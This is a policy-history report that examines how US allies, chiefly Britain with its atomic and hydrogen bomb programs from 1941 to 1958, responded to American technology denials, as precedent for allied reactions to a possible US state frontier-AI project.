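# How US allies have responded when denied American strategic technology, from the atomic bomb to frontier AI

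## What it means to deny an ally a technology, and how allies can respond

Since the 1940s, the United States has several times refused close allies a strategic technology in which it led, or given them reason to fear that it would. Britain and France built their own nuclear weapons. European countries jointly built the Ariane rocket and the Galileo navigation satellites. Other allies considered their own nuclear programs and dropped them, some under American pressure. The same problem arose with AI in June 2026, when a US Commerce Department order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two leading models from the American company Anthropic, cutting allies off for 18 days.

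These cases may help predict whether US allies would build their own advanced AI if the United States kept its best systems inside a government project. No such project exists yet, so the older cases are the closest thing to evidence. They need careful interpretation, because an ally that built a rocket after an American refusal did not necessarily build it because of the refusal.

In this report, a *denial* is a total, partial or conditional refusal by the US government to let an ally have, use or learn about a technology. A *rival program* is an ally's own effort, alone or with other allies, to produce the capability that Washington refused it.

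### Proposals for a state AI project

In a state AI project, the US government would direct or own the development of the most advanced AI, work that private companies now do. The best-known proposal came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to monitor the security implications of trade with China. In its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), the commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program", a reference to the secret wartime effort that produced the first atomic bombs, to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and would beat the sharpest human minds at every task. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, and this was the first of its 32 recommendations.

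The commission gave few details about the project. It wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI-related items a "DX rating", the highest federal priority rating for defense orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the project would have to rely on contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the rest to the executive branch. The plan sounds more like a very large procurement program than a government laboratory.

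In a more drastic version, the government could pull all AGI development into a single project under its direct control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) analyzes this scenario without taking a position on whether it is likely or wise. The government might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept defense contracts. If it used those powers to take most of the available computing hardware, nobody outside the project could train a leading model. Ownership of the companies wouldn't change, but the effect would be close to nationalization. Lawyers disagree about whether the act allows this without action by Congress or the courts.

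The project's secrecy would matter a great deal to an ally. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) contrasted the Manhattan Project, which was classified and military-led, with the Apollo program, which was public and civilian-led. They estimated that each cost about 0.4 percent of US economic output a year, or some $100 billion at today's scale. They preferred Apollo as a model, partly because they thought an attempt to keep AGI knowledge secret would probably fail, since the main technical ideas have been spreading around the world since 2017. If they are right, a state project could withhold its latest results from allies but not the general method, so a rival program would already have much of the basic knowledge when it started.

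Americans disagree about government control of AI, largely for domestic reasons. The journalist Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wanted to take the technology out of the hands of "oligarchs". The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues against government control and says that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central control.

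The nuclear comparison has become routine in Washington. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons thinks the comparison misdirects policy, and cites two experts who point out that nuclear weapons have no parallel to AI's public release as a generally usable and improvable capability. This difference also matters for allies, because their companies and ministries already use American AI models, whereas the United States never put atomic bombs on general sale. A state AI project that shut allies out would probably take away models they use every day, or leave them with older versions.

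The Genesis Mission is not such a project, but it is easy to mistake for one, partly because of the language used to launch it. President Trump signed the founding order on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The White House announcement, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), instead cites Apollo as the inspiration.

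The Genesis Mission is a science program. Its founding order directs the Department of Energy to join its supercomputers and the government's scientific datasets into one platform, train scientific models on it, and use AI to test hypotheses and automate laboratory work. The goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). By October 2026 the mission had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Despite that title, the founding order never mentions AGI and gives the government no control over any AI company.

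Eleven of the private firms taking part as partners committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The total is about 2 percent of what Chessen and Martell's comparison implies for a single year of a Manhattan-scale effort. The order leaves room for allies by asking officials to look for international scientific collaboration where appropriate, although outside collaborators must pass vetting and comply with export controls.

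Some supporters of a national AGI project also regard Genesis as something less. Benson Pham, in the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, called it a "government-lab scientific platform" and proposed building an industry-led AGI consortium around it. Pham went too far in writing that Genesis has no mechanism for bringing in private industry, since the eleven companies made their commitments through such a body. But donating computing credits does not put the companies' most advanced work under government direction.

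### Nuclear and AI terms

A fission bomb, the ordinary atomic bomb, works by splitting heavy atoms. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which split more atoms, and this chain reaction runs through the material in about a millionth of a second. Only *fissile material*, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium, can sustain the reaction in a weapon. A country can make highly enriched uranium in an enrichment plant, by separating the useful isotope, which is less than 1 percent of natural uranium, from a nearly identical one. Or it can run uranium in a reactor and then chemically extract plutonium from the intensely radioactive spent fuel. For most countries that have tried, producing fissile material has been slower and more expensive than designing the bomb.

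A hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb as its trigger. The fission explosion compresses and heats a second stage containing forms of hydrogen, whose atoms fuse and release enough energy to make the weapon up to hundreds of times as powerful as an early atomic bomb. Secret knowledge matters more for hydrogen bombs than for simple fission bombs because the added difficulty is mostly in the design. A country can have working atomic bombs and plenty of fissile material and still not know how to make the second stage work.

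In AI, a *frontier model* is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. Because the label moves as models improve, legislators look for something they can measure. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, reported that European Union law sets a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations used in training, while California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶. Legislators are concerned about harm, and the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) mentions mass casualties and billion-dollar damage. For an ally worried about denial, the relevant measure is how far its own best model trails the best American one in capability.

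*Compute* is the processing power that trains and runs these models. Analysts often count it in equivalents of one Nvidia H100, a data center chip. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, reaching the legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. Compute is the nearest thing AI has to fissile material because it is physical, expensive and slow to accumulate. The comparison is loose, because anyone can buy chips legally unless a government intervenes, and better software keeps reducing the number of chips needed for a given result.

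A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts until the model works. They fit in a file, and whoever has the file and enough hardware can run the model. Most leading American companies keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access over the internet, so they can withdraw access in minutes. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published the file, and nobody can recall it afterwards. Weights have no good nuclear counterpart, because they are the finished product and yet a thief can copy them as easily as a blueprint. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. The risk of theft is an argument for a state AI project, and for secrecy in that project.

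### Four kinds of denial

Refusing an ally *knowledge* means withholding designs, data and contact with experts. The standard example is the McMahon Act of 1946, which made it illegal to share classified atomic information with any foreign country. An ally with good scientists can often rediscover what was withheld, so the refusal mainly causes delay and expense.

An ally that is refused *materials or parts* may know how to build the technology but be unable to get the uranium, guidance components or advanced chips it needs. It then needs an industry to produce them, as well as scientists. If only one or two companies in the world make a part, building that industry may take longer than building the technology itself.

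The government can also refuse a *finished product*, such as a weapon, a satellite launch or a model. The June 2026 directive did this by stopping foreigners from using two models, though it left them free to train their own.

Refusal of *assured use in a crisis* is harder to see, because in ordinary times the ally has the product or uses the service every day. But it has no guarantee that the United States will not switch the service off, attach conditions to it or keep it for American forces when the ally most needs it. European governments worried about this with GPS, the American satellite navigation system, even though anyone could use it for free. A rival program built for this reason is hard to defend in a budget debate, because most of the time it duplicates something that already works.

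A state AI project could involve all of these, and some of the denial might be accidental. If the government's chip orders had a DX rating, they would be filled first, and an ally's orders to the same American suppliers would wait, even though nobody in Washington had decided to refuse that ally anything. The project's training methods might also be classified, and the resulting model might be available only on American servers, on terms that Washington could change.

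### Five responses

An ally can *lobby for access*. This costs little, and it may work if the ally has something to trade, such as bases, intelligence, raw materials or a factory on which the American program depends. It can *build alone*, keeping full control but paying the full cost. It can *build with other allies* and share the cost, but they must agree on who leads, where the factories go and who may use the result. It can *find another supplier*. This is a real option in AI. Pham observed that Chinese open-weight models have a significant and growing share of use worldwide. An ally that turned to them would replace its dependence on the United States with some dependence on China, although no one could suddenly take away a published model that it runs on its own machines. Or it can *accept dependence* and spend the money on something else, which can be the sensible choice for a small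 country or one that trusts Washington.

Governments rarely choose only one response. A country might rent an American frontier model for its civil service, pay for a domestic laboratory and keep an open-weight model in reserve while its ambassador asks for better terms. The responses also affect each other. A half-finished rival program can give an ally more leverage when it lobbies, since the Americans may prefer a partner to a competitor. A promise of renewed access can also reduce political support for the program at home.

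*Sovereign AI* means AI capability that a country controls itself, but people blur these distinctions by using the phrase for anything from a local data center full of American chips to a domestic frontier model. Only some of these projects are rival programs. A data center that runs a licensed American model on American hardware may be useful and may keep data at home, but the ally is still exposed to several of the denials described above.

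### Tests of cause and effect

Five questions help to separate the effect of a denial from everything else that was going on at the time.

1. *Did the program begin before the denial?* If it did, the denial cannot have started it, though it may have sped the work up or changed its purpose. Dating a program is less simple than it sounds. Governments often pay for research years before anyone decides to build, so the date of that decision matters as well as the date of the first laboratory.
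2. *What other motives were there?* Prestige and jobs are the usual ones. So is doubt about whether the United States would really fight on an ally's behalf, which an ally can feel while enjoying excellent access to American technology. A denial also gives ministers a convenient public argument for something that they wanted anyway.
3. *How long did it take, and what did it cost?* A program that delivers after fifteen years leaves the ally without the capability for fifteen years. In AI, where a model can fall behind within months, an equal delay would be far more damaging than it was with rockets.
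4. *How much dependence remained?* A European satellite with an American component may still need an American export license. Some rival programs moved the dependence to a less visible place.
5. *Did access return, and why?* It is tempting to conclude that the ally built the thing and thereby earned its way back in. Sometimes that may be true. But access can also return because a common enemy became more frightening, or a new president took office, or American companies wanted the sales.

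None of these alone is enough to show that a denial caused a program. The case is fairly strong when the program began after the denial, at great cost and with few other motives, but most cases are less clear. The sample is also biased, because completed projects are easier to remember than studies that a cabinet shelved. Counting only Britain, France, Ariane and Galileo would make it look normal for allies to build their own technology, so the count should also include the allies that considered nuclear weapons and gave them up.

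## 1943 to 1952: Britain loses American cooperation and builds an atomic bomb

Britain was the first country to decide to build an atomic bomb. In the spring of 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at Birmingham University, worked out that a moderate amount of highly enriched uranium would make an extremely powerful explosive. A committee of senior scientists backed the idea in July 1941, and by September Prime Minister Winston Churchill and the chiefs of staff had agreed to build the weapon as fast as possible. They gave the project the cover name Tube Alloys.

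President Franklin Roosevelt then proposed a joint project. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, the British showed no enthusiasm because they thought they were ahead. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had already told him that whoever owned a uranium enrichment plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world. However much Cherwell trusted a neighbor, he did not want to put himself "completely at his mercy". He made this core argument for a national bomb in 1941, five years before the McMahon Act.

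Within a year the positions had reversed, and the Americans were reluctant to let British scientists into their program, the Manhattan Project, which was growing quickly under General Leslie Groves. Britain didn't have the steel or the skilled workers for even a pilot enrichment plant. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for Tube Alloys, worried that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset".

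### Promises between two leaders

Churchill and Roosevelt settled the dispute at Quebec on 19 August 1943. They promised in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943, Atomic Archive text) never to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or telling anyone else about it. A Combined Policy Committee of American, British and Canadian members would oversee the work. Churchill let the president decide what share of any postwar commercial benefits would be fair to Britain.

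The two leaders set different rules for scientific research and for large plants. Scientists working on the same part of the project could exchange information fully. The committee had to approve each arrangement for sharing information about the design, construction and operation of large plants, and the test was whether sharing would help finish the bomb sooner. This wording gave British engineers no claim to information for building a plutonium plant after the war.

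As a result, the British learned far more about bombs than about making fissile material. According to the Churchill Archive's *Churchill and Nuclear Weapons*, about two dozen British scientists, along with several European physicists who had settled in England, joined the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. But the Americans kept British scientists out of the factories that produced plutonium.

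In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill initialed a second document, an aide-mémoire (a short record of what they had agreed), at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. It provided for full collaboration on military and commercial uses after Japan's defeat, until both governments agreed to end it. Roosevelt never showed the document to anyone in his government. After he died in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy, so Secretary of War Henry Stimson had to ask the British for one. Churchill explained in his covering note, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, that a special section of the Air Ministry had photographed the document and a trusted officer had flown it out.

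Neither promise bound Congress, which could override both with an ordinary law. Churchill and Roosevelt had avoided a treaty because it would have needed the Senate's approval, and a debate would have exposed the project. Their understanding also depended heavily on the two of them remaining in office. Roosevelt died before the war ended, and Churchill lost the July 1945 election to Clement Attlee's Labour Party. Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013).

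### The refusal and the McMahon Act

The new leaders, President Harry Truman and Attlee, repeated the promise on 16 November 1945, when they and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. The talks to carry it out collapsed within six months. R. Gordon Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, later explained why in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*.

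While officials were drafting a replacement for the Quebec Agreement, Britain announced that it would build large reactors to produce plutonium. The Americans questioned whether they should help build them in a country so exposed to attack. They also feared having to register any new agreement with the United Nations, which was then discussing international control of atomic energy. In April 1946 the negotiators gave up and referred the matter to their governments. Attlee complained to Truman that Britain had voluntarily given up its own atomic projects during the war and was now entitled to American help. Truman replied that he had understood "full and effective cooperation" to mean basic science only, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed.

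So the denial began in the executive branch, months before Congress acted. The British reactor plan was one of the reasons for it, although the usual account is that the refusal led to the British program.

The McMahon Act then turned a policy that Truman could have reversed into a law that only Congress could change. Senator Brien McMahon mainly wanted to move atomic energy from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and his bill originally allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. In February 1946, the public learned of a Soviet spy network in Canada that included Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the wartime project in Montreal. According to Brown, the news helped the opponents of sharing, and the title of the bill's information section changed from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information".

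Truman signed the act on 1 August 1946. It banned sharing "restricted data", a new legal category that covered civilian as well as military information, and the maximum penalty for violations was death. The act made no exception for Britain, and few members of Congress could have known of a reason to make one.

The spy case was only part of the explanation. The UK government's *What's the Context?* (2022), an essay by its official historians, adds that the Truman administration hoped to use its monopoly as leverage over the Soviet Union, and that the American military wanted exclusive control of the weapons. American officials also knew that scientists returning from the Manhattan Project made Britain the next most likely country to build a bomb, and they did not think it was in their interest to help.

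### Whether the act caused the British bomb

According to the British government fact sheet *The History of the UK's Nuclear Weapons Programme*, the McMahon Act ended wartime collaboration, "following which" Attlee's government decided in 1947 to resume an independent program. The dates are right, but this account leaves out the previous two years.

British officials began contingency plans for plutonium production in September 1945, the month after the bombing of Hiroshima. In November, Churchill told Parliament that he took it as already agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, and nobody challenged him. By April 1946, still before the act became law, the government had announced its production reactors, saying that they would supply material for research and for eventual "industrial or military application".

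The formal decision came after the McMahon Act. On 8 January 1947 a small committee of ministers, known as GEN 163, met for the only time and approved work on atomic weapons under special secrecy. The ministers responsible for spending were not there. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. His most quoted remark, "we've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it", comes from Sir Michael Perrin, an official who recalled it on television in 1982. Brown places the remark at the January meeting, while other accounts place it at a meeting in October 1946. Both meetings took place after the act, so the remark is not evidence that ministers would have felt the same without it.

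*The collapse and resurrection of the Anglo-American nuclear relationship, 1945-1958* (Holmes, 2016) quotes better evidence from the records of a ministerial committee that met in December 1946. Attlee's first preference was a satisfactory system of international control, but if that failed, Britain would not "acquiesce in an American monopoly". The ministers also worried that supporting international control might spoil their chances of getting "special privileges" from the Americans. Four months after the act, they still hoped for access, and they intended to have atomic energy even if they didn't get it.

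British leaders also had other motives. Many in the government still thought of Britain as a global power and assumed that such a power needed the most advanced weapon. They also knew that the Soviet Union was interested in the bomb, although they had no idea how much its spies had already sent to Moscow. And they hoped nuclear research would help industry recover.

Doubt about American protection was probably the most important motive. In January 1947 the United States had no treaty obligation to defend Britain, and NATO was more than two years away. Margaret Gowing, who wrote the official history of the program, concluded that Britain had to make its own atomic deterrent if it wanted to be sure of having one. Even if the United States had shared all its bomb designs, Attlee could not have been sure that an American president would use the bomb to defend Britain.

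The act therefore did not start the British program, and Britain would very likely have built production reactors without it. The act could still have affected how much of the work Britain had to do alone and how long that work took.

### What Britain gave up for the modus vivendi

Britain had uranium, which the Americans badly needed. Under an interim arrangement of July 1946, the two countries split new ore equally, most of it from the Belgian Congo. By late 1947 Britain had far more than it could use, and the American program was running short.

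Some senators were also angry about the consent clause in the Quebec Agreement. At a meeting that November, Senator Arthur Vandenberg warned that he would propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if the administration failed to get rid of the clause and secure the ore, according to a *Memorandum of Conversation* by Defense Secretary James Forrestal. Britain was nearly bankrupt and was counting on that aid, which became the Marshall Plan.

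The result was the *modus vivendi* of 7 January 1948, an informal arrangement that replaced the Quebec Agreement and did not need the Senate's approval. Under Secretary of State Robert Lovett explained the terms to Congress in a *Statement by the Under Secretary of State* (1948). Britain gave up its right to be asked before the United States used the bomb. The United States would get all of the Congo's uranium production for two years and draw down most of a British stockpile of about 3,200 tons. The British negotiators had arrived with Cabinet instructions not to ship any uranium. Lovett thought that plain speaking about American needs had changed their minds, but he was addressing Vandenberg's colleagues and was unlikely to credit Vandenberg's threat in front of them.

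In return, Britain got an exchange of information in nine agreed areas, including the design of some natural-uranium reactors, as far as American law allowed. Lovett assured Congress that "we stand to learn more than we give". He had reason to play down what the United States was giving, but Arneson later confirmed that it had shared less than Britain wanted. Cooperation became harder still when Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who was secretly a Soviet spy, told the Combined Policy Committee that Britain was going to build atomic weapons.

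Britain made a poor bargain, because it traded uranium, its best source of leverage, for information that American officials could still withhold. The bargain was perhaps less foolish than it looks, since the veto it gave up was probably unenforceable and it had no immediate use for most of the ore.

Britain soon missed the veto. American bombers able to carry atomic weapons had been based in England since 1948, so a nuclear war that Washington started could have brought Soviet retaliation on British cities. Attlee flew to Washington in December 1950, after Truman had spoken publicly about using the bomb in Korea. According to Ambassador Philip Jessup's *Memorandum for the Record*, Truman told Attlee that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. Truman said no, because if a man's word wasn't any good, writing it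 down didn't make it any better. American officials then replaced the promise with more cautious language in the joint communiqué and asked the British to delete the original from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged but kept it in their own files, so Britain again had little more than a president's personal assurance.

### The failed talks of 1949

By 1949 the Truman administration wanted closer cooperation, but Congress was the obstacle. Secretary of State Dean Acheson's *Memo of Telephone Conversation* (1949) records that two senators, William Knowland and Eugene Millikin, had submitted their resignations from the joint atomic energy committee by mid-July. The State Department's *Record of the Meeting of the Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy* (1949) shows that Millikin said later that month that the United States held all the aces and should play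 them. At the same meeting, Senator Bourke Hickenlooper called any plan to give away American secrets "offensive" and thought the administration's proposals were illegal.

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, ending the monopoly that the act was supposed to protect. Talks among the three wartime partners opened in September. The State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1949) record that the British told the Americans they already had the resources and information to make and test weapons by themselves. The British program then included two production reactors and a uranium enrichment plant. The claim was useful in the negotiations, and Britain confirmed it by testing its own bomb in 1952.

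Even so, Britain was prepared to suspend production. TIME's *Atomic Age Bombs for Britain* described a British proposal under which the United States would make bombs for all three countries for at least three years, while Britain continued its research. In exchange, Britain wanted full access to information and some of the bombs stored on British soil. A United Press report in the Wanganui Chronicle, *Partnership In Atomic Weapons* (1949), went further and said Britain and Canada would give up any idea of making their own bombs.

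These are press accounts of secret talks, and they disagree about whether Britain was offering a pause or a permanent end. If either is roughly right, by 1949 the refusal was doing a good deal to keep the British production line open, though it had not given Britain the idea of building a bomb. The request for bombs on British soil also fits the worry about protection, since Britain was willing to let someone else make the weapons if it could be more confident of having them in a war.

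The talks were unfinished when British police arrested Klaus Fuchs on 2 February 1950. Fuchs had fled Nazi Germany, become a British citizen and worked at Los Alamos. He now headed theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research center. American codebreakers had helped identify him as a Soviet agent, and he confessed to passing on secrets he had learned at Los Alamos. On 1 March a London court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

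The three governments suspended their talks. Senator Millikin said that Americans would have to take an inventory to see whether they had any secrets left, according to a report in the Press, *Official U.S. Discussions* (1950). Acheson later wrote that the talks went into "a deep freezer" and did not resume while he was in office.

Fuchs was only partly to blame for the failure to agree on a joint program. Knowland, Millikin and Hickenlooper had opposed sharing for months before anyone in Congress had heard of him, and the United States had already secured the uranium it wanted. Brown thinks there was only a "small prospect" of a joint program by then. The UK government's *What's the Context?* (2020) likewise concludes that the case did not change the fundamentals of atomic cooperation. But Fuchs did give opponents of sharing an excellent argument. He had reached Los Alamos through the wartime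 partnership, so they could blame the partnership itself for the leak. Maclean's defection in 1951 strengthened that argument.

Congress loosened the act slightly in October 1951, but the change fell well short of the partnership Britain had asked for. *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed the government to share certain restricted data with other countries, subject to restrictions and a decision by the president.

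### From natural uranium to a test

By then the British had made substantial progress toward their own bomb. They had chosen plutonium for the first one, largely because it let them begin without an enrichment plant.

Natural uranium is a weak fuel, so a reactor has to slow the neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Slow neutrons are more likely to split the useful isotope. The British used graphite blocks for this in two large reactors at Windscale, on the northwest coast of England. Some neutrons hit the more common isotope instead and turned a little of it into plutonium. Fans blew air through the graphite to remove the heat, whereas the American plutonium reactors used river water.

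Workers then removed the uranium fuel and left it to cool while the most intense radioactivity died away. Next they dissolved it in acid and used solvents to separate the plutonium from the uranium and the waste. The chemistry was manageable in a laboratory, but at Windscale they had to do it by remote control, behind thick shielding, in equipment that nobody could safely enter to repair.

Using plutonium also meant that the bomb had to work by implosion. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium into another. Plutonium from a reactor gives off too many stray neutrons for that method. The chain reaction would begin before the pieces had fully come together, and the bomb would blow itself apart with little force. In an implosion bomb, ordinary explosives surround a ball of plutonium and squeeze it evenly from all sides, fast enough that the chain reaction starts when the metal is at its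 densest.

The wartime partnership helped Britain design its bomb. British scientists, including William Penney, who led the British design team, had been at Los Alamos when it developed implosion for the Nagasaki bomb. The McMahon Act could not prevent the team from rebuilding the design from what its members remembered and could recalculate. Fuchs also contributed until his arrest.

Britain exploded its first atomic device on 3 October 1952 in the Monte Bello Islands, off the northwest coast of Australia. The explosion was similar in size to the one at Nagasaki, which the Churchill Archive puts at the equivalent of 22,000 tons of TNT. The test came five years and nine months after the formal decision, and seven years after the first plans for plutonium. The Royal Air Force received its first atomic bombs in November 1953, but the UK government dates their operational service on the new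 V-bombers only from 1956.

Ministers had known from the start that they could not afford the program, and the UK government's historians say nobody could have justified it on economic grounds. Attlee's government was very discreet about the work. Churchill spent years attacking Labour for failing to build a bomb, and learned how far the work had progressed only when he returned to office in October 1951. Even then he wondered whether Britain needed to manufacture the weapon, and said it should have "the art rather than the article". He expected to talk the Americans into sharing nuclear technology again. Cherwell persuaded him to continue the program, and Churchill's visit to Washington in January 1952 produced no agreement on sharing.

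Christopher Hinton, the engineer in charge of building the British plants, thought being shut out had the advantage of making the British think for themselves. This is largely convincing for the factories. The Americans had kept British scientists out of their plutonium plants even during the war, so Hinton's engineers had little to copy, and they built air-cooled reactors that differed from the American ones. British scientists also produced work that the Americans wanted. In 1947 Vannevar Bush, one of Washington's most senior science advisers, argued that the United States needed the exchange with Britain because the British had made advances in basic science.

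The idea applies less well to the weapon, since the British design grew out of what its designers had learned at Los Alamos. Attlee had asked Truman for plant information because it would have solved Britain's problems sooner, and according to the Churchill Archive's account, the McMahon Act made the British bomb take longer and cost more. Hinton's remark showed a good attitude for an engineer who had no choice in the matter, but it doesn't show that Britain was better off without American help.

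The test did not restore full cooperation, which resumed only in 1958. One month after Monte Bello, the United States exploded a thermonuclear device at Eniwetok atoll in the Pacific, which put Britain behind again.

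## 1952 to 1963: Britain builds a hydrogen bomb and regains American cooperation

Churchill had hoped to persuade the Americans to share atomic secrets again, but the Monte Bello test gave them little they wanted. The Americans had been making atomic bombs for seven years and were already moving on to hydrogen bombs. One congressman said that exchanging atomic secrets with Britain would be like trading a horse for a rabbit.

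The device the Americans exploded at Eniwetok on 1 November 1952 was too big to use as a weapon because it needed refrigeration to keep its hydrogen fuel liquid. On 1 March 1954 they tested a much smaller one with solid fuel. Its *yield*, the energy its explosion released, was equal to 15 million tons of TNT, or 15 megatons. This was more than twice what they had expected and nearly 700 times the yield of the Nagasaki bomb. Britain was making atomic bombs so slowly that it had only ten in 1955.

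### The decision of 1954

In December 1953 Churchill told President Eisenhower that Britain did not intend to develop a hydrogen bomb. The Royal Air Force thought that atomic bombs would be enough for most targets. But on 27 July 1954 the British Cabinet approved a hydrogen bomb.

The main reason ministers gave was status. A committee of senior ministers concluded in June that Britain had to "maintain and strengthen our position as a world power" so that it could influence world affairs. The head of the Royal Navy, Admiral Rhoderick McGrigor, wanted Britain to be able to claim membership of the "Allied H-Club". Ministers also hoped that the weapon would restore the nuclear relationship with the United States and give Britain some influence over American defense policy.

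Britain also had reason to hurry. Fallout from the March test had reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and the public outcry led to calls for a halt to testing, an idea that interested Eisenhower's government. A halt before Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb would have left it permanently behind.

The American refusal to share was therefore only one motive among several. The decision followed the American and Soviet tests of 1952 to 1954 much more closely than the McMahon Act. Ministers cared so much about status that they would probably have wanted a hydrogen bomb even if the Americans had offered them the design. Without such an offer, British scientists had to work out the design themselves.

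### The Grapple tests

The wartime partnership was much less useful for the hydrogen bomb than it had been for the atomic bomb. Two British scientists, one of them Fuchs, had attended a conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in 1946, but the design discussed there turned out not to work. Penney's laboratory, which had moved to Aldermaston, west of London, had to find a working design.

The second stage must be compressed before the exploding first stage blows it apart. The first stage's X-rays can do this because they travel much faster than its blast. A heavy casing channels them around the second stage, and they crush it inward, making the fusion fuel dense and hot enough to burn. The British called the first stage Tom and the second Dick, and until early 1956 they thought they might need a third, Harry. They learned something from the radioactive debris of Soviet tests, some of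 which the Americans had told them about under the modus vivendi. They also ran some of their calculations on an IBM 704 computer bought from the United States. The American denial covered weapon designs, but it had gaps even before Congress changed the law.

Britain also had difficulty finding a test site. Australia would not allow hydrogen bomb tests on its territory, and New Zealand refused to lend its remote Kermadec Islands. Britain settled on Malden Island and Christmas Island in the central Pacific for the tests, code-named Grapple. The United States also claimed Christmas Island but let the British use it.

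| Date | Device or test | Yield in megatons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May 1957 | Short Granite | 0.3 | Two-stage device, far below its intended yield |
| 31 May 1957 | Orange Herald | 0.72 to 0.8 | Very large fission bomb; its fusion fuel probably added little |
| 19 June 1957 | Purple Granite | About 0.2 | Two-stage device, weaker than the first |
| 8 November 1957 | Grapple X | 1.8 | Two-stage device, the first to work as intended |
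| 28 April 1958 | Grapple Y | About 3 | Two-stage device, with much of the energy from fusion |

The government publicly described the first test as a successful thermonuclear explosion. Some historians have called this a bluff, while others point out that the device was thermonuclear, though its performance was disappointing. American observers could probably tell how well it had worked. After the third test, William Cook, Penney's deputy, told the commander of the task force, "We haven't got it right," and said they would have to do it all again before a test ban came into force.

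Duncan Sandys, the defense minister, asked why Britain should bother with a hydrogen bomb, since Orange Herald already met most military needs. Cook replied that huge fission bombs wasted expensive fissile material, could not exceed about a megaton and were too heavy for missiles or smaller aircraft. Sandys was unconvinced but let him continue. The designers made the first stage more powerful and reduced the second stage from 14 layers to three, so that it would compress better.

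The test on 8 November exceeded its predicted yield of one megaton by so much that it damaged buildings and fuel tanks on Christmas Island. A last series in August and September 1958 included tests of smaller, lighter first stages. Testing then stopped under an international moratorium, and Britain never again tested in the atmosphere.

### Two changes to American law

Congress had begun to relax the McMahon Act before any of these tests. *Public Law 703* (1954), which replaced the act, let the Defense Department tell allies about the external characteristics of American weapons, including their size, weight, shape, yield and effects, as long as this revealed nothing important about the design of the nuclear parts. An ally could learn enough to carry an American bomb or plan for its use, but not enough to build one. Allies did not need their own weapons programs to qualify.

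Britain and the United States signed an agreement under the new law on 15 June 1955. It helped the Royal Air Force adapt its bombers to carry American bombs, which stayed in American custody. The British Treasury refused to pay for the conversions because it feared they would make the British force less independent, but the government overruled it.

In 1956 the administration offered Britain technology for nuclear-powered submarines, which the attorney general had said the 1954 act allowed. Members of the joint congressional committee on atomic energy disagreed with his reading of the act, and they also doubted Britain's ability to protect secrets. With an election approaching, Eisenhower withdrew the offer.

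The larger change came on 2 July 1958, when Public Law 85-479 (US Congress, 1958) allowed the president to authorize exchanges of secret weapons data with another country if the data were necessary to improve its ability to design, develop or make atomic weapons. The country also had to have already "made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". This progress requirement applied to transfers of nonnuclear parts of atomic weapons and of fissile material for weapons too, but not to transfers of submarine reactors or their fuel.

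Some later accounts wrongly place the "substantial progress" condition in the 1954 act, perhaps because that act contains a similar phrase. The act required an ally to be making "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defense, which it could presumably do with troops or bases.

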